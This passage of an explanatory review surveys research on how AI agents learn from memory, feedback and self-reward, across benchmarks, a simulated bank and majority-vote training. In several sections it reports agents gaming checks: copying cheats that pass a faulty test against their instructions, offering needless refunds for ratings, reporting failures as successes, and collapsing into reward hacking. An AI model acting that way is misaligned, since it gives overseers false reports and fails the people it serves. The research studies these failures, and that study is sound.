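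In principle, a perfect reader could never do worse with the full history than with a summary of it, because it could always write the summary itself. Real models are not perfect readers, and a good summary may help them find what matters in a long transcript. Li and colleagues say the gem example illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that compression explains the difference in the averages. They suggest linking each stored rule to the episodes it came from, so the agent can check the evidence when something unexpected happens.

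### Comparing an agent with its own forgetful twin

The learning gain compares late attempts with early ones, which works well only if the tasks stay about equally hard. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use a different comparison. They run the same system on the same problems twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start before every problem, and define gain as the difference:

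gain on problem *t* = reward with history − reward without history.

If a problem is unusually hard, it is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

The benchmark has six domains: fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Two or three specialists checked that each task was realistic and that experience with early problems should help with later ones.

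In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A right answer earns 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. One question asks how many reviews of electronics come from verified purchases. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent starting from scratch might need three and earn 0.80, so the gain would be 0.13.

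After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated prices for electronics but keep the old column, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. They also remove some of the dates for musical instruments, give one table a new name ending in "legacy", and have another table take over its role. An agent has to notice that some of what it learned is no longer true.

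Because rewards in the six domains use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the most the system could have gained. If the average reward is 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, then

normalised gain = (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

A stronger system that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also have a normalised gain of 25%, because it would have closed a quarter of a smaller gap. In the database task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code averaged about 0.21 without history and 0.55 with it, a normalised gain of 44%.

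Averaged over all six domains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in context had the highest normalised gain, at 25.4%. The same model gained 23.9% in Claude Code and 18.2% with a notepad it edited itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain history, 7.8% with the notepad, and 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run compared with $18 for plain history.

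Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but one such system, Mem0, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, level with plain history. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. The margins of error are mostly between 3 and 9 points, so the exact order at the top is also uncertain. The results do show that adding a memory system can make a capable model learn less, and that no system came close to using all the available experience.

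The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026. Plain history and Claude Code tied at 24.1%, both using Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 22.4% and plain history 18.9%. The newest model listed was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, and there were no figures for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A history can also make a system worse. In the poker task, the agent plays 120 hands against an opponent whose style changes several times. The opponent calls every bet at first and later bets aggressively. Sonnet 4.6 in the notepad setup won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it kept notes. Five of the twelve systems did worse with their history in this task. Asawa and colleagues ran the version without history only once per system, so part of the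 difference could be chance. But notes about how the opponent used to play could easily mislead the agent after the style changes.

### Office work with feedback and a second try

Games and puzzles don't show how well agents would do in ordinary jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents 120 tasks that more than 50 professionals wrote based on their own work in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five assignments, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that the old version lacks, measures how one bug distorts a counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the patched design and drafts a notice for customers, reusing earlier findings as it goes.

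A separate AI agent grades each assignment against an average of 27 criteria, and a submission passes only if it meets all of them. The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole exam twice. In the first run, agents had one submission per assignment. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could revise its work once. The agents kept their memories from one task to the next in both runs.

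Claude Code with Opus 5 had the highest pass rate both with one submission (42.2% of the 600 assignments) and with feedback and a second try (47.7%). The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved much more, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and one combination got slightly worse.

The second run added both feedback and another chance, so these improvements are not gains from memory in the sense of the other two benchmarks. Another chance helps even an agent that learns nothing. If an agent passed 60% of the time and each try were independent, it would pass at least once in two tries 84% of the time. The actual effect was much smaller. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 95 of the 120 tasks with one submission and in 103 with two, which suggests that it usually couldn't repair a failure even when it knew roughly where the problem was. Zhao and colleagues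 point out that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require another comparison, with the agent's memory reset to its starting state before each task.

The steep drop along the ladder could also occur with a constant pass rate. In the second run, the median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks but completed all five in only 8.3%. An agent with a constant 61% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 8% of ladders, since 0.61⁵ is about 0.08. Later assignments have more criteria, so a constant rate might reflect some learning, but we can't tell from the totals.

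Grading adds more uncertainty. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of criteria, but an assignment has about 27 of them. If disagreements fell at random, about 57% of assignments (1 − 0.969²⁷) would contain at least one. The disagreements probably cluster in the criteria that are hardest to judge, so the true figure is likely lower. Even so, a single wrong judgement can cause an otherwise perfect submission to fail and end the ladder.

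### Wrong beliefs that survive the evidence

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. But agents can also abandon a sound view too quickly. In the sales task, an agent forecasts demand for 75 combinations of product, shop and year, then receives one score for all of them. After scoring 0.945, one agent decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York, including those of a king-size bed frame. It changed the bed frame forecast to about 230 every year. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided that it had predicted too few sales, so it raised the forecast to 321 in the first year and 580 four years later.

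One number for 75 forecasts can't show which were wrong, and each year's new sales data covered only one of the three shops. The agent had a full record and received feedback promptly, but it attributed a small change in the total to one product without much evidence. Learning from even less information, such as a single bit for success or failure, requires ways to work out which decisions led to the result, and a transcript alone doesn't provide them.

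A model can also know the rules and still fail. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly recorded which guests could not stay next to each other or in certain rooms, but it gave each guest the first safe room available and had none left for the last one. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. *S3Gym*, which compares giving a model raw histories, giving it summaries and training its weights, also finds that improvement depends heavily on the task and often fails to transfer.

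### Stopping too soon

The gem game also shows that keeping the raw record doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep testing. In one OpenCode run, Opus 5 could consult its earlier attempts, but after one failed fusion it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

Whether it should have experimented depends on how many episodes were left. Suppose trying a new fusion would lose the agent 40 points in that episode and had a 10% chance of revealing a plan worth 600. With five episodes left, the expected benefit over the remaining four is 0.1 × 4 × 174, or about 70 points, which is more than the 40 lost, so the test is worthwhile. With two episodes left, the expected benefit is only about 17 points, so repeating the known plan is better. Always repeating the best known plan therefore works badly early in a sequence, though it works well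 near the end.

People seem to explore more than frozen models do. Li and colleagues compared the top three students in each fixed game with Opus 5 agents using the simpler memory methods. Consecutive episodes scored 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents on a similarity measure where 1 means the two series of actions were identical. After a score fell, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents 52 times out of 238 (22%). The agents' figures include runs in which the model had no record of earlier attempts, so the comparison exaggerates how much agents with a record repeat themselves.

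Stronger evidence comes from a real board game, Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes how several leading models played its opening section 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted towards the score, so the models were free to experiment in the others. Before each attempt, a player builds a deck of cards, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model chose a single type for at least half of its unscored attempts, and some chose the same type for all of them. As of July, scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played.

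### When the record no longer fits

Earthborne Rangers is also too long for the simplest kind of memory, which is to keep the full text of every earlier attempt in context. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a model's context fills up more than once in that attempt. Each time, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If a model fills 250,000 tokens of context twice per attempt, ten attempts come to about five million tokens, five times the context limit of a model like Claude Fable 5.1. The model therefore has to write any specific details it will need later in its notes.

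Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures how much earlier attempts help by comparing a run of ten attempts with a run of two. In both, the score is the better of the final two attempts. In July 2026, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or even negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. The models still had frozen weights and kept their own notes. Epoch AI observes that more capable models write better notes, so July's result no longer holds.

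An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The timing of compaction also matters, but its effect differs between models. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points worse when compaction came earlier, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points better. Having more of the original text helped the first model and apparently hindered the second, which fits the mixed results for summaries in the text games.

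Even when a history fits, using it takes more computation as it grows. At 20,000 tokens per episode, a context of one million tokens is full after 50 episodes. The raw-history method in Li and colleagues' games then drops the oldest episodes, whether or not they contain the most important lesson. Methods that change the weights avoid this limit but risk catastrophic forgetting.

### Results that arrive on time

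In nearly all of these tests, the agent gets informative results while it is still working. The text games respond to every action, the database returns rows within moments, and even the office exam grades a submission before the next assignment begins. Many deployed systems get their results months later, in a different place, or not at all. The gains therefore show what a frozen model can do once it has a record of results.

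The survival task in Continual Learning Bench comes closest to those conditions. The agent analyses data from 20 medical studies in turn, each covering different kinds of patients, and estimates survival for 36 groups every time. It never learns how accurate its estimates were, so it can improve only by noticing how the studies fit together. This task produced the least learning of the six, and seven of the twelve systems did worse with their history than without it. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the data and the difficulty of combining studies, so the missing scores may be only part of the explanation. In one run, a study left out family history, education and memory tests, which the agent had seen measured in earlier studies. The agent decided that the 28 groups defined by such measures didn't apply and submitted the same three survival figures for all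 of them.

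## A bank's service agent that is told whether it succeeded

A bank's customer-service agent usually gets much less feedback than the players of those text games. After the customer leaves, the company may learn only whether the agent solved the problem. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether a frozen agent can improve from this success-or-failure signal alone, and how much more it improves if someone also gives it the right answer.

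### From a conversation to a written rule

The simulated bank comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). It has about 700 linked policy documents, which the agent has to search because its instructions contain none of the bank's rules. Another model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent can look up and change the bank's records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so opening the wrong account counts as a failure even if the conversation was friendly. Published success rates for leading models were around 25%, and only about 40% when the model was given the relevant documents.

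Tablan and colleagues had each agent attempt all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds, for a total of 388 conversations per agent. They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing between conversations. In the second, it keeps notes and is told after each conversation whether it succeeded. In the third, it also gets the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

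Suppose a customer wants a card with high cash back and no annual fee. The agent searches the documents and applies for card A, but the database should have shown card B. After the conversation ends, the agent gets one more turn, with the whole conversation in context, to write a note. If it has only the verdict, its instructions allow only a warning, such as "when a customer wants high cash back and no fee, do not apply for card A", and forbid guessing the right answer. If it has the correction, it writes a "verified rule" to apply for card B, and the software rejects the note if a crucial name or amount is missing. After a success, the agent writes a verified rule in both conditions.

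The agent stores each note with a question that a later agent might ask. In the next round, the simulated customer makes the same request in different words. The software doesn't insert notes automatically, so the agent has to search for the rule and recognise that it applies.

With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the agent solved this many of the 97 tasks:

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
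|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Verdict only | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Verdict and correction | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 | 17.0% |

The verdict raised the average rate to 1.6 times what it was without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from the verdict is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Why one bit mostly preserves successes

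If the agent is told it was right, it knows that everything it did was good enough and can do the same again, but if it is told it was wrong, it has ruled out only one course of action.

Suppose a task has 20 plausible courses of action and only one is correct. An agent that picks at random and has no memory has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and an 18.5% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. If the agent never repeats a known failure, its chance of succeeding at least once rises only to 20%. If it also repeats any success, its chance of succeeding on a given attempt rises from 5% on the first to 10%, 15% and 20% on the next three. An agent that is corrected after its first failure could succeed on every later attempt.

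The bank results look similar. The agent told only whether it succeeded solved 16 different tasks at least once, compared with 13 for the agent without memory. After solving a task, it solved the same task again in the next round 88% of the time (23 of 26). Some tasks are easy, so even the agent without memory did so 61% of the time (11 of 18). These numbers are small, and the margins of error overlap.

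The verdict also doesn't show which step was wrong, so a warning could tell later agents to avoid a correct one.

How much an agent gains from being told whether it succeeded depends on what it can see for itself. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compares a robot-control agent that is told the official result of each attempt with one that isn't. Over 20 attempts at each task, the agent that was told installed a gear 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the other, but put a peg in a hole only 65% of the time, compared with 90%. Each agent had only one sequence of attempts per task, so some of this is probably chance. Across eight such comparisons, the average score in the last five attempts was 98 with results and 90 without, so the agent could apparently learn a lot from watching its own attempts. The bank's agent can't easily do the same, because choosing the wrong card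 may look just like choosing the right one.

### What corrections add

The agent without memory never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. Mistral Large solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 with only the verdict.

Some of these successes would probably have happened anyway. Tablan and colleagues chose the 84 tasks because one agent had failed them four times, and another agent without memory would have solved a few by luck. The other two agents solved 3 of these tasks in 168 attempts in the first round, before they had any notes on them. At that rate, an agent without memory might solve up to about six of the 84 in four rounds. The 22 successes are well above that, but the 5 are not.

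Corrections didn't reliably fix a task either. The agent showed the ideal pattern of one failure followed by three successes on only four of the 22 tasks. On another seven, it succeeded once and then failed in every later round. With corrections, it repeated a success only 65% of the time, perhaps partly because its successes included harder tasks.

Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, completed an average of 24.8% of tasks without memory and 39.7% with corrections. By the fourth round it still failed 49 of the 97 tasks, even though it had received the right actions after every earlier failure. The agent still has to find the rule, recognize that it applies and carry it out in a new conversation, sometimes by persuading the customer to do something.

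### Notes that another model can use

Tablan and colleagues then froze the notes that each model had written from corrections and gave them to the other model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Sonnet's notes, compared with 17.0% while building up its own. The comparison is a little unfair because the 17.0% is an average that includes a first round begun with no notes. By the fourth round, Mistral succeeded 23.7% of the time.

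Sonnet also benefited from the weaker model's notes, rising from 24.8% to 31.4%. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at tasks that it had never solved without memory but that the other had solved while writing those notes. For Sonnet, there were only seven such tasks. A company that replaces its model could therefore keep some of what the old one learned.

### Repeated tasks and cached answers

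One could object that the notes are just stored answers to the same 97 questions. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation goes differently and that the notes also work for another model. The second point is weak because the other model faced the same tasks, so a list of correct answers would have helped it too.

The first round is more informative. By its later tasks, the agent had notes from most of the others, but Mistral solved only 9 tasks with corrections, compared with 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. The notes therefore helped when a situation came back, but there is little sign that they helped with new ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the bank's tasks depend on separate rules, and they don't claim to have tested new kinds of task. The result is still useful because many real requests recur.

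All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the test. They released their data and code, but ran each condition only once and tested the verdict-only condition on just one model, Mistral.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, independently tested two other memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, mainly on web-browsing tasks that don't repeat in this way. The agents received true verdicts. On one set of tasks, ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 percentage points in the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. Repeated runs also varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. An early chance event can affect which notes an agent writes, and those notes then affect what it does next.

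### When the verdict itself is wrong

Every verdict at the simulated bank was correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, wrong or missing, but they place noise outside the paper's scope and leave it to other parts of Spark, such as the one that ranks notes by estimated trustworthiness.

Even a small error rate in the verdicts could matter a great deal for an agent that usually fails. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 conversations, and 10% of verdicts are wrong. It will be told it was right after 9 of its 10 successes and also after 9 of its 90 failures, so half of its verified rules will record mistakes. At a success rate of 40%, the share would be about 14%. The agent's instructions also forbid it to contradict or weaken a verified rule. That makes sense when every verdict is correct, but it would also keep false rules in place when some are wrong.

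An agent that grades its own work can get the grades wrong much more often. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that models marked 31% to 54% of their own wrong answers as correct.

Better memory systems can tolerate some noise by waiting for more evidence. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a safety filter that learns from users' reports. It judges each general rule by a cautious estimate of its accuracy. Suppose the system starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, and scores each rule at the value that its true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. A rule with no contradictions then scores 22% after one confirmation and 87% after 20. In simulations, the system continued to work well when 20% of the reports were wrong. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) also reports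 that performance declines gradually, without collapsing, when 10% or 20% of verdicts are wrong. But a bank that sees a situation only once or twice can't wait for 20 confirmations.

### Bad lessons from true verdicts

A model can draw a bad lesson from a true verdict, because a good decision sometimes turns out badly. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 tasks with two tools each, one that worked 80% to 93% of the time and one that worked 50% to 70%. A model wrote a lesson after the better tool had failed by chance. A new session of the same model then saw the lesson, the latest failure and the full record of both tools. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

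The effect was clear in six of the 11 models and smaller or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5. It was larger when the record didn't say that failures were independent, but in that case switching might be a reasonable response to a possible fault. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, cut the worse choices to 3.1%.

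Luck can also make a bad method look good. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a map website sometimes failed to load, so an agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the earth's surface rather than the distance by road. Some of the estimates happened to pass, and the agent saved the method. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used the formula on later tasks.

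A correction can also mislead if it supplies the answer to one question without the method for finding it. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity). The user had none, so the right answer was "N/A". The part of the system that wrote lessons had access to this answer, and it generated a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent then answered "N/A" on three related tasks that did have answers, and failed each of them in all eight attempts. A later version hid the answer from the lesson writer and filtered out lucky successes. Its lessons explained how to sort and check the projects, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

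Good lessons can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), tools changed without warning, and agents with a record of earlier successes stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience.

### How errors accumulate in memory

A wrong note affects more than the next task, and removing it later may not undo its effects. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) shows that an agent that follows a wrong example may save its own flawed attempt as a new example. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a bad rule leaves behind the records of what the agent did under it, and the agent may derive the same rule from them again.

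Their remedy is for the agent to keep its records but write fresh guidance for each task when it needs any, and delete that guidance afterwards. With the model Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded at 54.7% of household tasks in a text simulation, compared with 26.7% when it kept its guidance for later. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was only 3.3 percentage points.

Removing bad notes helps. In customer-service tasks where people had confirmed that a retrieved note was wrong, *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that removing it raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. The same error still occurred in 30% of attempts, down from 50%, so the note was evidently not the only cause.

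### When a cheat passes the test

Feedback can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a service agent that notices that customers leave good ratings after refunds and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. To test models, they wrote histories in which a shortcut had scored well, then presented a new case where the shortcut would do harm. Leading models of the time still chose it in more than 60% of cases. One model told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

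This is a form of reward hacking, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed that it can spread between frozen agents through a shared record. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

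When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents also cheated without an example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

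Seeing a cheat and seeing the verdict on it seem to affect agents separately. When Vaid left the cheat unchanged but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat no longer suggests that cheating is allowed, but it still gives agents working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

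Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect carried over through the notes.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had passed. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

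These rates come from tasks that made honest success impossible, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

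After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

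## Models trained on their own judgement of their answers

The bank's agent improved because someone told it whether it had succeeded. A released model answers many questions without that feedback. It can still write several answers to the same question and compare them, and researchers have trained models using only how far the answers agree.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. Earlier methods, dating back to at least 2022, had a model imitate those of its own solutions that matched its majority answer. This one uses reinforcement learning, and trains the model on the test questions themselves without showing it the answers. For each question:

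1. The model writes 64 solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, meaning that the program treats it as correct.
4. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.

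The updated model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Zuo and colleagues tested this on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were right before and after training. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

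| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The first model scored almost as high on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the real answers. Training on one set of problems also raised its scores on the others.

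These gains are large, but they don't come from learning from consequences. The training never used the official answers, so it would have produced the same weights if those answers had all been different.

Some of the improvement probably comes from better presentation. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, a lower share than of the medium ones, and its solutions averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. Afterwards it got 71% right with an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones may be failing to finish or to state its answer properly. It is also unclear how much the vote itself contributes, since *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites research in which even random rewards helped some models.

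### What a vote strengthens

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when three, four or all five samples are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

So the vote is right about 68% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. With 65 samples, these figures become about 95% and 5%. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong.

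In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two-answer questions, the error from having too few samples shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but the error from the model's most likely answer being wrong doesn't shrink at all. They add that a model generally can't detect this second kind of error without outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

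Training on the vote then widens the gap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) considers training in which each round fully optimises the reward, with a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the previous version. Each round would then multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*). If each round doubled the odds, a wrong answer that started at 60% would rise to 75%, 86% and then 92%, while the right answer would fall from 40% to 8%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but the paper proves that it still converges on the initial majority answer, as long as that answer remains the majority and every update increases its share.

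Whether training improves the model overall depends on how often its most frequent answer is right. Suppose the model answers 100 two-choice questions, and it gets 70 of them right 60% of the time and the other 30 right 40% of the time. It averages 54 right answers before training. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer to each question, it then gets 70 right. If it instead starts out getting 30 of the questions right 60% of the time and the other 70 right 40% of the time, the same training lowers its score from an average of 46 to 30.

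Voting suits open-ended mathematics better than two-choice questions because wrong answers tend to scatter. The right answer can win with 20% of the samples if no wrong answer gets more than 5%. On AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's output. The vote initially picked the right label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and so correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it helps explain why the method works.

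The lucky hits don't stop a wrong label from training the model towards a wrong answer, though. Suppose ten solutions give the wrong answer 204 three times, the right answer 113 once, and six other wrong answers. If the label is 204, six of the ten rewards are correct, but training still makes 204 more likely and 113 less likely.

Training on one question also affects a model's answers to others, which the two-choice arithmetic leaves out. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. In 22 cases it became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. But when they trained it on each of six problems for which the most rewarded solution was usually wrong, it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. This kind of transfer may explain a result on AMC in Zuo et al.'s tests, where one model ended more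 than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote. Under the two-choice arithmetic, that initial accuracy would be the ceiling.

### Sharpening, and the limits of information

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this kind of process sharpening. The model gives each response *y* to a question *x* a score *r*(*y* | *x*), called the self-reward. A sharpened model returns, at least approximately, the response with the highest self-reward.

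The simplest self-reward is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. A model writes one token at a time, so it may not produce the response to which it assigns the highest probability. Scoring an existing response is easy, but finding the most probable one can mean searching through an enormous number of them. Huang and colleagues had models write 50 responses and keep the most probable, which often worked better than choosing the most probable token at each step. They then trained models on the selected responses, so that a single attempt captured some of the benefit of 50.

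The improvement comes from what they call "hidden knowledge", which the weights already contain but the model has trouble using. The base model therefore has to produce good responses often enough for the method to find them. If a good response turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 50 will include one only about 5% of the time.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the limit precise. Let *M* be a fact about the world, *W* the model's weights, *Q* the questions it trains on, and *Y* anything that the training computes from them. Write I(*M*; *Y*) for the information that *Y* carries about *M*, meaning how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *M*. If the computation has no other input connected with *M*, then

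I(*M*; *Y*) ≤ I(*M*; *W*, *Q*).

Suppose a landlord introduces a new lease after the model's training ends. The lease is equally likely to require thirty or sixty days' notice, and neither the model's weights nor users' questions contain any clue about which. The model says "thirty" 55% of the time, for reasons unrelated to this lease. Training the model on its own majority answer could push that to nearly 100%, but the answer would still have only a 50% chance of being right. This is another example of the hopeless case from partial monitoring.

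A model can still improve by thinking, because the theorem limits how much information the inputs contain, and a model with limited time may be using very little of it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that extra computation can make more of the existing information accessible without adding any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further and defines a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, by which computation can create information.

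The mathematical question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" can be answered without any further facts about the world. Even if 50 of 64 samples give the wrong factors, a program can still check that 83 times 97 is 8,051, regardless of how many samples agree. Similarly, a proof checker can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules.

Some tools also bring in new facts. If a model runs a command on a live server or looks up a customer's balance, it gets information that was in neither its weights nor the question. That information is another input, so the right-hand side of the inequality has to include it.

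### Collapse under prolonged self-reward

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn a perfect score by giving the same answer every time, without solving anything. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, and rewarded it when its answer matched the one it gave most often to the same problem. At first its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did when rewards were based on the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about double its starting level, and then collapsed. By the end the model was reward hacking. It produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, while its reward jumped.

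He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

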